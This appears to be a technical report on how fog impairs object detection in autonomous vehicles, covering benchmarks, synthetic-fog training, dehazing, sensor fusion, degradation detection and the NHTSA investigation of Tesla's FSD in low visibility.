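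The loss at a fixed threshold may be larger than these recall figures show, because the software that researchers commonly use to test YOLO sets the threshold separately for each test set, at the value that best balances missed objects against false reports. A car would have to adjust its threshold to the weather to get the same benefit.

A detector can lose more objects in fog even when its confidence scores match its accuracy. If its scores drop because it is right less often, the scores are still accurate, but more real objects fall below the confidence threshold and the car discards them. Mahin and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For the YOLO versions, it stayed at about 1 to 2 percentage points in both clear weather and fog, while it grew from 20 to 24 points for Faster R-CNN and from 44 to 53 for DETR. This measure covers only the boxes that a detector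 reports, so it leaves out the objects that the detector misses entirely.

### Lidar and combined sensors

Detectors that use lidar usually report each object's position in three dimensions. The 2023 benchmark of 3D detection introduced two widely used tests for these detectors, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, which apply up to 27 kinds of distortion to the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes. The synthetic fog affects both camera images and lidar points. The scores below are averages over five fog strengths, for cars on KITTI-C and for ten types of object on nuScenes-C.

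| Detector | Sensors | Benchmark | AP, clear | AP, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | lidar | KITTI-C | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| 3DSSD | lidar | KITTI-C | 80.0 | 45.9 |
| Focals Conv | lidar and camera | KITTI-C | 85.9 | 44.6 |
| RoboDistill (2026) | lidar and camera | KITTI-C | 88.1 | 85.8 |
| CenterPoint | lidar | nuScenes-C | 59.3 | 43.8 |
| BEVFormer | cameras | nuScenes-C | 41.7 | 32.8 |
| BEVFusion | lidar and cameras | nuScenes-C | 68.5 | 54.1 |
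| RoboDistill (2026) | lidar and cameras | nuScenes-C | 70.5 | 68.0 |

Adding a second sensor doesn't always make a detector more robust to fog. On KITTI-C, the fusion detector Focals Conv lost nearly half its AP, while the lidar-only PV-RCNN lost 6 per cent. The benchmark paper attributes this to fusion detectors taking in errors from both sensors when fog degrades both. Lidar-only detectors aren't always robust either, as 3DSSD shows. On nuScenes-C, BEVFusion lost about as large a share of its AP as the camera-only BEVFormer, but it still had the highest score in fog of the ten detectors in the 2023 test.

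*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) introduced RoboDistill, one of the newest detectors, which lost only 2 to 3 points in fog on both benchmarks. It builds on SAM, a general-purpose image model trained on more than 11 million pictures. But its developers first trained the image part to restore clean pictures from distorted ones, using every type of distortion in the benchmark, including its fog. Michaelis and colleagues had warned against such training for their own benchmark, because they wanted to measure how models handle distortions absent from their training. RoboDistill's scores show how well a detector can handle a kind of fog it was trained on, and they may overstate how well it would handle real fog.

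Some of the loss occurs because fog shortens the lidar's range. In the simulated dataset with graded fog, the lidar received almost nothing from beyond about 36 metres when visibility was 50 metres. Even within 40 metres of the car, a lidar detector trained on light fog scored 91.3 in light fog and 75.5 in dense fog. Adding radar to a detector that used a camera and lidar raised its score by about one point at each density, but it still lost 11 points from light to dense fog.

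### Can the car still stop in time?

Whether a loss of range is dangerous depends on speed. A car's stopping distance is v × T + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, T the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car travels 13.9 metres before the brakes act and 19.3 metres while braking, about 33 metres in all.

The simulated lidar's 36-metre limit exceeds the stopping distance by less than 3 metres, which the car covers in 0.2 seconds. The practical margin is even smaller, because a detector needs several lidar points on an object and a tracker usually needs more than one frame. On a slippery road, where the car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 38 metres, which is longer than the lidar's range. In the denser fog of the French chamber, the real lidars had a range of less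 than 25 metres. A car that detects obstacles only from 25 metres away can stop in time from at most about 42 km/h.

The camera studies above don't report the distance at which a detector first finds an object. The fog equation gives an idea of the difficulty, since it shows how much of an object's contrast is left at the point where the car must start to react:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Contrast left, visibility 100 m | Contrast left, visibility 50 m | Contrast left, visibility 25 m |
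|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 15 m | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| 50 km/h | 33 m | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 80 km/h | 72 m | 12% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 100 km/h | 105 m | 4% | 0.2% | 0.0003% |

In all three fogs, the car would have to react to an obstacle beyond the limit of visibility at 100 km/h, but it has a usable image at 30 km/h. A single AP for all objects within 100 metres doesn't reflect this difference. If a detector loses half its AP because it misses cars 80 metres away, a robotaxi in a 30 km/h zone may still stop safely, but one on a motorway may not.

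## Which methods make perception work better in fog?

Engineers can train a detector on foggy images, remove the fog from each image before detection, or add sensors that work better in fog. In simulation, training on foggy images recovers nearly all of the average precision (AP) lost to fog, while removing the fog recovers about half at best. In real fog, training on synthetic fog has helped much less. Extra sensors have given clearer gains, but only when the software can rely less on a sensor that is failing.

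### Training on synthetic fog

Mohamed and Huang used their fog generator, Clear2Fog, to measure how much this training helps. The program adds matching fog to clear photographs, lidar scans or both, based on a single visibility setting. It estimates the fog's brightness only from pixels more than 1,000 metres away, which are mostly sky, and limits the result to the range found in real foggy photographs.

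They took 270,000 clear daytime images from Waymo's cars and made two foggy copies of the set. In one copy, visibility was always 150 metres. In the other, each scene had one of five visibilities between 50 and 300 metres. They trained separate detectors on each of the three sets, three times over, and tested them on about 150,000 other images. The Faster R-CNN detectors had these average APs:

| Training images | Clear test images | Fog, visibility 150 m | Fog, visibility 50–300 m |
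|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 33.5 | 26.4 | 24.9 |
| Fog at 150 m | 29.3 | 31.9 | 30.5 |
| Mixed fog, 50–300 m | 30.8 | 31.9 | 31.2 |

At 150 metres' visibility, training on foggy images closed more than three quarters of the gap to the clear-weather score. It also lowered the clear-weather score by 4.2 points when the training images had a single fog density and by 2.7 points when they had a mixture. Neither training set included clear images. Adding some might reduce this loss, but Mohamed and Huang didn't test that.

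In synthetic fog tests, a small training set that includes foggy images can work as well as a much larger set of clear ones. A detector trained on a tenth of the mixed set, about 27,000 images, scored 25.5 in mixed fog, compared with 24.9 for one trained on all 270,000 clear images.

Training on mixed fog densities also took less data than training on a single density. A Faster R-CNN trained on three quarters of the mixed set scored 30.3 in mixed fog, against 30.5 when trained on the whole single-density set. A second detector, YOLOX-S, showed the same pattern. Mohamed and Huang describe this as a 25 per cent saving in training data. But three runs per detector are too few to show that two scores are equal, and at 150 metres' visibility, training on the smaller mixed set gave a measurably lower score, 31.1 against 31.9.

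Panwar and colleagues also compared training on mixed fog densities with training on a single density, using three-dimensional detectors and their simulated dataset. A lidar detector scored 78.3 in dense fog when trained on a small mixture and 76.4 when trained only on dense fog, although the mixture contained about a fifth more scenes. A detector that combined lidar and cameras did better when trained only on dense fog, scoring 77.6 compared with 75.0 for the mixture. For each test, they reported the score from the stage of training that did best on that test, which inflates all the scores and makes gaps of two or three points hard to interpret.

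### How much real data is synthetic fog worth?

Mohamed and Huang also tested their detectors on 1,140 real foggy images from the *Seeing Through Fog* recordings. The detector trained on clear images scored 6.5, the one trained on a single fog density 6.3, and the one trained on mixed fog 5.9. Synthetic fog therefore gave no benefit by itself. All three scores are very low, probably mostly because the recordings come from a different camera and from northern Europe instead of the United States.

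They then trained further on the real images, using about 800 for training and about 170 for the final test. A detector that went straight from general-purpose training to these real images scored 25.5. Detectors that had first trained on 270,000 synthetic images did slightly worse, scoring 24.5 and 24.9. The synthetic images helped only after the researchers raised the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, to ten times its usual value. The scores were then 25.7 for the single density and 26.1 for the mixture.

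The best gain from the foggy Waymo images was thus 0.6 points. The gain of up to 1.2 points reported in the paper's abstract came from Multifog KITTI, an older synthetic dataset with only 7,481 images. The comparison also favours synthetic data somewhat, because the score for real images alone comes from the usual learning rate. In a separate test, detectors first trained on KITTI images with mixed fog from Clear2Fog averaged 27.2, a gain of 1.7 points, but with a standard deviation of 1.4 points across runs.

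In this study, adding 270,000 synthetic images to 800 real ones improved the detector very little. The results don't show how many real images a given amount of synthetic fog can replace. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of real images.

### Learning from foggy images without labels

Real foggy images are easier to collect than to label. Domain adaptation uses them without labels, alongside labelled images from clear weather. Yuhua Chen and colleagues brought the idea to object detection in 2018 with DA Faster R-CNN. They attached a small classifier to the detector and trained it to tell, from the detector's internal features, whether an image was clear or foggy. The detector learns to find objects in the clear images and, at the same time, to make this classifier fail. If L_det is the detection loss and L_dom the classifier's loss, the detector minimises

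L_det − λ × L_dom,

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. Once the features no longer reveal the fog, the skills learned on clear images should carry over to foggy ones. There is no guarantee of this, because the training can also make the features alike by discarding details that the detector needs.

*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) tested two other methods on real dense fog, with visibility below 100 metres. ADDA aligns features in a similar way, while CyCADA redraws clear images in the style of bad-weather ones and keeps their labels. Neither method helped in dense fog, although both had trained on samples of the bad weather in the evaluation data. For cars of moderate difficulty, the unadapted camera detector scored 78.3, ADDA 78.1 and CyCADA 77.0. In clear weather, ADDA lost 5 points and CyCADA gained 2.

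Domain adaptation had little to correct in this test, because the unadapted detector scored only 75.8 in clear weather and scored higher in fog. The fog score was higher probably because the foggy scenes were simpler, with fewer cars hiding one another. Domain adaptation might help more where fog lowers the score more, but it still needs foggy images, and dense fog is rare.

### Removing the fog first

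Removing fog from an image, or dehazing, means solving the fog equation for the clear picture. This requires the transmission t at every pixel, which a single photograph doesn't provide directly. The dark channel prior, a method from 2009, estimates t from the observation that almost every small patch of a clear outdoor photograph contains a pixel that is nearly black in at least one colour. In fog, nearly all of that pixel's brightness in that colour comes from the veil, L × (1 − t). If deep fog has a brightness of 180 and the darkest value in a patch is 90, then 1 − t is 0.5, and half of the original contrast remains. The method can go wrong on a white wall, which has no dark pixels even in a clear picture.

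Panwar and colleagues compared dehazing with training on foggy images, using the same simulated scenes and the same type of detector, YOLOv8m. They tested two dehazing methods, the dark channel prior and a newer neural network, DehazeFormer-S. They used DehazeFormer-S both as released and after further training on pairs of clear and foggy images from the dataset. They then ran the dehazed images through a detector trained on clear images, which scored 69.2 in clear weather.

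| Method | Visibility 165 m | Visibility 100 m | Visibility 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dehazing | 56.1 | 45.9 | 27.2 |
| DehazeFormer-S, as released | 58.5 | 50.1 | 32.7 |
| DehazeFormer-S, further trained | 60.9 | 55.9 | 41.5 |
| Dark channel prior | 62.7 | 55.7 | 43.8 |
| Detector trained on fog, no dehazing | 69.3 | 71.6 | 64.7 |

The best dehazer at each fog density recovered between 40 and 50 per cent of the average precision lost to fog, while training the detector on fog recovered nearly all of it. A dehazer can amplify the remaining contrast, but it can't restore a car that no longer has any. A detector trained on fog can learn which faint outlines tend to be cars.

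In moderate fog, the fog-trained detector beat the clear-weather score. Panwar and colleagues suggest that the fog hid distracting background but left the labelled vehicles, all within 100 metres, detectable.

This comparison favours training on fog in several ways. The researchers trained a separate detector for each fog density and tested it on that same density, but a car would need one detector that handles all densities or a reliable way to choose between several. They never trained a detector on dehazed images, which might have narrowed the gap between the two methods. The fog equation also adds no camera noise, so the simulated images may preserve faint outlines that a real camera would lose.

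Panwar and colleagues did not test the fog-trained detectors on clear images either, so it is unknown whether fog training makes them less accurate in clear weather. A car that uses dehazing could avoid any such loss by switching it off in clear air and using its original detector, but it would first have to detect that the fog had gone.

### Why better-looking images didn't help the detector

The dark channel prior helped the detector more than the further-trained DehazeFormer-S did in light and dense fog, and about as much in moderate fog, even though it scored far worse on two common measures of image quality. Researchers usually grade dehazers by how closely their output matches the clear original. One measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), 10 × log₁₀(255² / E), where E is the average squared error per pixel. DehazeFormer-S's PSNR was 10 to 13 decibels higher, so its squared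 error was at least ten times smaller. The other measure, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. The dark channel prior's SSIM was even lower than that of the untreated foggy images.

Suppose one dehazer makes every pixel 30 steps too bright but leaves every edge intact. The average squared error is 900, and the PSNR is a poor 18.6 decibels. Another dehazer reproduces the scene perfectly, except that it erases a distant car that covers one pixel in a thousand and differs from its background by 60 steps. The average squared error is 3.6, and the PSNR is an excellent 42.6 decibels. The first image is much more useful to a detector, despite its lower PSNR. The dark channel prior makes errors more like the first kind, because it strengthens contrast but makes colours less natural.

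Human judgement of realism was also a poor guide to detector performance in Mohamed and Huang's study. In 440 comparisons, 22 people preferred the fog from Clear2Fog to that in Multifog KITTI 93 per cent of the time. But when the two kinds of fog were used to prepare detectors for real fog, with the same density range and depth model, the detectors scored 27.2 and 27.9, a difference well within the variation between runs. A developer choosing a dehazer or a fog generator should therefore compare how well the resulting detectors perform.

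### Weighting sensors by their information

Thick fog occurs in only about 0.01 per cent of typical driving in North America, according to Bijelic and colleagues. They therefore designed a fusion network to handle fog without foggy training data. It combines an ordinary camera, a lidar, a radar and a gated camera, which blocks most of the glare from nearby droplets. The network first converts all the data to the camera's viewpoint, so that the same position in each sensor's image shows the same part of the scene.

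It then measures how much information each sensor provides in each part of the image. It takes patches of 16 by 16 pixels and counts how often each value occurs. If p_i is the share of pixels with value i, the patch's entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

A patch of blank fog, in which all 256 pixels have the same value, has an entropy of 0. If the pixels are spread evenly over 16 values, the entropy is 4 bits. At several stages of processing, the network turns these entropies into weights between 0 and 1 and multiplies each sensor's features by them. The sensors' branches exchange features between stages.

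The network learned to use the weights by training only on clear-weather data. That data covered both day and night, and the cameras provided little information in the dark. The researchers also switched off sensors at random and set their entropy to zero. This training taught the network to rely on the other sensors wherever one had low entropy, whatever the cause. Fog was new to the network, but it also lowered a sensor's entropy by making its data uniform.

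The scores below are for cars of moderate difficulty in real weather. Every detector had trained only on clear weather.

| Detector | Clear | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 25.2 |
| Camera only | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| All four sensors, combined at the start | 76.6 | 69.2 |
| All four sensors, combined at the end | 78.0 | 68.5 |
| All four sensors, exchanging features | 80.3 | 77.3 |
| The same, with entropy weighting | 85.6 | 81.5 |

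The entropy weighting added about 4 points in dense fog and 5 in clear weather. Exchanging features mattered more in fog, where it added nearly 9 points over combining the sensors at the end. Bijelic and colleagues report that neither training on synthetic fog nor removing weather effects from the images changed their method's lead.

The advantage over the camera alone was 3 points in fog, compared with 10 in clear weather. In dense fog, the camera alone scored 0.2 points higher on the easiest cars. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of reliability, because it only measures how varied the data is. Random noise has high entropy, and a patch of false lidar echoes might too.

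### More sensors for distant pedestrians

Palladin, Dietze and colleagues (2024), in *SAMFusion*, use the same four types of sensor but locate objects in three dimensions. Their network combines lidar and radar features according to distance, as

f(d) × lidar + (1 − f(d)) × radar.

The weight f(d) is close to 1 near the car and falls with distance, at a rate the network learns. Lidar therefore has more influence at close range, and radar has more further away. Many fusion detectors use only lidar to propose where objects might be, so they can miss an object that the lidar fails to detect. SAMFusion also takes proposals from the radar and the gated camera.

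Palladin and colleagues report that, in real fog, their method helped most with distant pedestrians. Between 50 and 80 metres, it reached an AP of 34.3, twice the 17.1 of the best competing method. Within 30 metres, the gain was 4 points. For cars, the gain was less than 1 point at both distances, perhaps because the labels leave out cars with fewer than five lidar points, the ones other sensors would help most to find.

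The competing methods had only an ordinary camera and a lidar, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the design from that of the additional hardware. In a test of the components, though, the method of combining sensors clearly mattered. For pedestrians at 50 to 80 metres in daytime, letting radar as well as lidar propose objects raised the score only from 28.9 to 29.5. Weighting the two by distance raised it to 35.6, and adding proposals from the gated camera raised it to 40.2.

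The scoring was lenient, since a reported pedestrian had to overlap the true one by only 10 per cent. Unlike the entropy network, SAMFusion was also trained on bad weather, so its results don't show how it would handle conditions absent from its training data. Outside fog, it did worse than the best competitor on cars at 50 to 80 metres at night, scoring 44.4 against 49.8.

### 4D radar and cars that share data

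A 4D radar measures an object's distance, horizontal direction, height and speed. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (Yazgan, Hamdard et al., 2026) adds such radars to cooperative perception, in which nearby vehicles exchange data. Sharing data could help in fog because a car 50 metres ahead senses the next obstacle through much less fog.

One method uses radar's speed measurements to emphasise moving objects. It first corrects for the car's own motion. If the car drives towards a parked van at 14 metres per second, the radar measures the van approaching at that speed, and the correction reduces this to zero. The network then strengthens its features wherever something is moving. Stationary objects keep their normal weight, so the method doesn't emphasise a car that has stopped in the fog.

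Yazgan and colleagues trained on clear simulated scenes and tested on foggy ones, with up to five cars sharing data within 70 metres. In light traffic, the AP was as follows:

| Sensors on each car | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar and camera | 67.4 | 33.0 |
| Radar and camera, motion emphasised | 64.8 | 65.1 |
| Lidar only | 69.5 | 36.0 |
| Lidar and radar | 72.5 | 63.1 |
| Lidar and radar, motion emphasised | 74.8 | 64.9 |

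Replacing lidar with radar nearly doubled the score in fog, but lowered it by 3 points in clear weather, or 7 in heavy traffic. The simulation didn't add fog to the radar data, so radar's stable performance in fog is partly an assumption. That assumption is reasonable because fog weakens radar signals very little, but the simulation also left out false echoes from reflections. No test compared cooperating cars with a car on its own, so the results support using radar but don't show whether cooperation helps.

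The radar method was also tested on real recordings from a single truck. In fog, lidar alone scored 25.8, and simply adding radar reduced this to 24.5. Emphasising moving objects raised the score to 31.0, and the full method, which also combines radar data from several moments, reached 33.8. The extra processing took about 3 milliseconds. The test covered only cars, and all its foggy scenes were on motorways.

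### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla relies on cameras and argues that additional sensors can make a car less reliable. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to choose which reading to use, and it may choose wrongly. For example, a false radar echo could make the car brake unnecessarily.

Several of the results above support this concern. In real dense fog, the two simplest ways of combining four sensors scored 9 to 10 points below the camera alone. AVOD, an established method for combining camera and lidar, scored only 26.3. On the truck, adding radar without further changes made detection slightly worse.

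With entropy weighting, however, the same four sensors beat the camera by 3 points in dense fog. To see why weighting matters, suppose a camera and a lidar both estimate the distance to a car, with independent errors and a mean squared error of 1 each. Averaging the two estimates lowers the error to 0.5. If fog raises the lidar's mean squared error to 9, the plain average has an error of (1 + 9) / 4 = 2.5, which is worse than the camera alone. But if the software can estimate these errors well and weights each distance estimate by the inverse of its mean squared error, the combined error is 1 / (1 + 1/9) = 0.9, slightly better than the camera alone.

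Radar also has a physical advantage in dense fog. At 25 metres' visibility, an object 50 metres away is nearly invisible in the camera image, but radar can still detect a large vehicle at that distance. If the camera shows only fog, the conflict between the sensors is a reason to slow down. AP may understate this benefit because people can't label objects hidden by the fog.

None of these experiments tested Tesla's software, which uses video from several cameras. The camera detector in the dense-fog test was a simple one that processed single images. The experiments refute the general claim that more sensors must add error, but they don't show how much safer a Tesla would be with radar. Radar and lidar also wouldn't help much with road signs, because the car needs its camera to read them.

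## Does the car notice when fog has impaired its view?

A car can respond to fog only if it notices that the fog has impaired its sensors, which engineers call degradation detection. The car can analyse the camera image, monitor the behaviour of its neural networks or compare its sensors with each other, but none of these methods reveals every object that fog hides. In the crashes that US investigators have reviewed, Tesla's driver-assistance software either missed the poor visibility or warned the driver only just before impact. Waymo's driverless cars recognised dense fog in San Francisco in 2023 but blocked a street when they stopped for it.

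### Why a detector's confidence gives little warning

A detector scores only the cars it detects, so a car completely hidden by fog gets no low score that could raise an alarm. For example, a detector might report four cars on a clear day, with scores of 0.92, 0.80, 0.62 and 0.54, averaging 0.72. In fog it might report only the nearest car, with a score of 0.85. The average has risen even though the detector has missed three of the four cars. An empty list is just as ambiguous, because a detector can return one for an empty road or for thick fog.

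Correcting the scores doesn't solve this. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reviews a 2024 study in which Kuzucu and colleagues applied a standard correction to a detector's scores on Foggy Cityscapes. The correction reduced the mismatch between scores and accuracy from 18.5 to 10.0, but the detector still located objects less accurately in fog.

### Signs of fog that software can measure

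The most direct way to detect fog is with a weather classifier, a network trained on images that people have labelled as clear, foggy, rainy and so on. The label "fog" alone is too coarse to guide driving. Fog with 600 metres' visibility hardly affects a car at 80 km/h, but at 50 metres' visibility the same car cannot stop within the visible distance.

Software can instead estimate visibility, for example from lane markings, which have much the same contrast at every distance in clear air. Suppose the paint is 80 brightness steps lighter than the asphalt at 10 metres and 44 steps lighter at 30 metres. The fog equation gives 44/80 = exp(−20β), so β is about 0.03 and visibility about 100 metres. Worn paint or patchy fog would make the estimate less accurate. The test can miss a wet lens, which may reduce the contrast of near and far markings alike.

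An out-of-distribution score measures how unlike the training data an image is, and it needs no examples of fog. In one common version, engineers run the training images through the network and record its internal features, which have a mean μ and a covariance Σ. For a new image with features z, the score is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations between an image's value and the training mean. If the feature averages 10 across the training images with a standard deviation of 2, an image with a value of 17 lies 3.5 standard deviations away, so its score D² is 12.25.

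Engineers must then choose the score that triggers the alarm. If 1 per cent of ordinary frames exceed it, a camera running at 30 frames a second produces a false alarm about every three seconds. Requiring a high score over many frames reduces false alarms but delays real ones. The training methods described earlier also conflict with this alarm, because fog is no longer unusual for a network trained on foggy images. Its out-of-distribution score may therefore stay low even when fog hides the car ahead.

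Comparing sensors avoids some of these problems. If the radar detects a vehicle approaching from 60 metres away and the camera image shows nothing there, at least one of them is wrong, and in dense fog it is probably the camera. Lidar can reveal fog even on an empty road, because fog shortens the distance from which the asphalt returns an echo. Comparing camera and lidar is less useful in thick fog, because both can miss the same car. In Waymo's newest system, lidar and radar maintain perception where the cameras' view is limited, according to Response.jp's *グーグル「ウェイモ」、第6世代自動運転システムで完全自律走行を開始* (2026). A car with only cameras can't check them against another type of sensor.

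### Disagreement between driving models

Another sign of trouble is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task. The networks tend to agree on familiar scenes because they learned from similar examples, but their training has not pushed them towards the same answer on unfamiliar ones.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built a planner on this idea. Each network k learned from recorded drives to rate how likely an expert driver would be to take a path y in a scene x. The rating is a log-likelihood, log q_k(y | x), and the ensemble's disagreement about a path is the variance of its ratings:

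u(y) = Var_k[log q_k(y | x)].

The cautious version of the planner chooses the path whose worst rating is highest. Suppose three networks rate a fast path through a junction at −1, −2 and −12, and a slow path at −4, −4 and −5. A planner using only the first network would take the fast path. The cautious planner compares the worst ratings, −12 and −5, and takes the slow path. A planner could also raise an alarm when the variance of the ratings is high. Here it is about 25 for the fast path and 0.2 for the slow one. A milder version of the planner averages the ratings instead of using the worst.

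The researchers trained their planners in one town in the CARLA driving simulator and tested them on road layouts not found in that town. A run counted as a success if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, average rating | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst rating | 87% | 88% | 42% |

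Each figure comes from only 40 to 70 runs, and the difference for unusual turns is within the margin of error. The gain in roundabouts is clearer, but the best planner still failed there more than half the time.

To test the alarm, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes per method that had led to a crash and looked at the readings four seconds before impact. Disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning sign, but a single network's rating was not. They also built a version that hands control to an expert when disagreement is high and then learns from the expert's actions. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, but it needed many and was prone to forgetting what it had learned before.

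None of these scenes contained fog, so the results are only indirect evidence about it. A roundabout is hard for the networks to interpret, but it is fully visible. In fog, all the networks receive the same incomplete data, and if it contains no trace of a stopped lorry, they may all predict that the road is free.

Object detectors have since been built that can similarly reject unfamiliar input. Taylor and colleagues describe a 2023 detector by Oksuz and colleagues that can reject a whole image and correct its own confidence scores. One version, trained on one collection of driving images and tested on another, missed 58 per cent of the objects, though only 13 per cent of its detections were false. It still used the confidence thresholds that suited its original data.

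### A threshold for each type of weather

A car that detects fog could lower its object detector's confidence threshold to keep more faint objects. Taylor and colleagues tested conformal risk control, a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. They left the detector, YOLOv8x, unchanged and aimed to miss no more than 20 per cent of objects on average.

The method needs n labelled images from one type of weather. For a threshold τ, let R(τ) be the share of objects missed in each image, averaged over the n images. The method picks the highest τ for which

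n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.2.

The extra 1/(n + 1) accounts for the worst case, in which the detector misses every object in the next image. With 128 images, R(τ) can be at most 19.4 per cent. If the next image is like a random draw from the same collection, the expected share of objects missed in it is then at most 20 per cent.

On DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, using a separate threshold for each type of weather kept the average share of missed objects between 18.8 and 19.4 per cent in all four. With a single threshold for all four, 25.1 per cent of objects in fog were missed.

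The separate thresholds produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image on DAWN. At 30 images a second, even the lower figure means 48 false boxes every second, although a tracker would discard those that don't persist. False alarms were far more common at night, when the thresholds that met the 20 per cent limit produced 43 to 117 per image on BDD100K. Lowering the threshold further can't remove all the misses, since between 11 and 18 per cent of objects received no matching box at any usable score.

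The guarantee is also limited to the average over many images, so a detector could miss everything in a fifth of them and still comply. It gives a pedestrian 10 metres away the same weight as a car on the horizon. Most importantly, it depends on the fog on the road resembling the fog in the calibration images. Fog lasts for minutes or hours, so a car that enters an unusually thick bank gets a long run of images that are all harder than the calibration set.

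The car also has to determine which threshold to use. Taylor and colleagues tried to identify the weather from the camera images alone, but their estimators "did not isolate fog". The guarantee therefore depends on detecting degradation some other way.

Taylor and colleagues' own proposal does not need a weather label. A second model uses the detector's outputs for each box to estimate p, the probability that the box marks a real object. An engineer sets λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. Keeping a box adds 1 − p expected false alarms, and dropping it is as bad as adding λp false alarms. The software should therefore keep the box if p is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1 per cent when λ = 10.

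This model was trained on BDD100K, and its estimates were too low on DAWN's fog images. Of the boxes it scored near the 9.1 per cent cut-off, 17 per cent were real objects, so the rule would discard more real objects in fog than the engineer intended. The main evaluation of the method is still to come. In early tests, setting a separate threshold for each type of weather didn't reduce the combined penalty for misses and false alarms compared with a single threshold.

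### Slowing down, warning the driver or stopping

To slow down by the right amount, the car needs to know how far away it can still detect an obstacle. If that distance is d, the reaction time T and the deceleration a, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

v = a × (√(T² + 2d/a) − T).

With a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², a car can stop within a range of 50 metres from at most 64 km/h, and within 15 metres from at most 30 km/h. This calculation requires the range, so an alarm that indicates only the presence of fog isn't enough. Braking hard is also risky because the driver behind is in the same fog.

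A warning helps a driver only if it comes early. At 100 km/h, a driver who starts braking one second after an alert needs that alert 3.8 seconds before reaching a stationary car. A driver who takes three seconds to look up and understand the situation needs 5.8 seconds, or about 160 metres. In dense fog the obstacle isn't visible at that distance, so the car has to alert the driver when it detects the fog.

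A driverless car has no driver to warn, so it must find a place to stop. Stopping at the edge of the road is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but in fog the car may have trouble finding a suitable space.

### The US investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, which means the driver must supervise it. On 17 October 2024 the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD, PE24031, after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the poor visibility was due to conditions "such as sun glare, fog, or airborne dust".

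On 18 March 2026 NHTSA raised the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and published two summaries, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The summary that closes the first stage lists nine crashes. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either failed to detect the conditions that impaired its cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, all of them cases where FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Gaps in Tesla's data prevented a consistent search for such crashes, so the true number may be higher.

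Tesla introduced its degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began to phase out radar. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opens the second stage of the investigation, extends it to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six recent incidents for analysis. In March the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

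An engineering analysis means NHTSA has found enough evidence to suggest a safety problem may be real, as Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains. The analysis can lead to a recall, but it is not a finding that the cars are defective.

The agency's summaries don give the number of fog crashes among the nine. The distinction between fog and glare matters for the remedy because glare overwhelms part of the camera's sensor with light, while fog scatters light from the obstacle before it reaches the camera. Tesla said in April 2025 that a new technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the effect of glare. If this means working with the sensor's raw brightness values, it might also preserve some faint contrast in fog, but it can't recover light that never reached the camera. Dust scatters light much as fog does, but a dust cloud can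 appear more suddenly and leave less time for a warning.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the removal of radar in a post reproduced in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He wrote that vision had become so good that radar was making the signal noisier. Replying to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight, he also said that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla has claimed that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions". The company didn't immediately comment on the March decision, according to EcoloAuto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla* (2026), which credits Reuters.

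In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA quoted both claims and asked whether they matched what the system could do. For each type of poor visibility, it asked how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured area once it comes into view, how long FSD then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. It also asked for FSD's greatest detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and for any conditions that the system can't recognise.

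In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and requested any studies of how well drivers respond to the new version. It also asked what Tesla had done to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had caused FSD to miss more real hazards. A quieter alert annoys drivers less, but a driver who has stopped watching the road may overlook it. NHTSA concluded from the nine crashes that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene.

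The letter also requested all material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* notes that the title might be ironic or refer to one narrow situation. The title doesn't prove that Tesla regrets removing radar.

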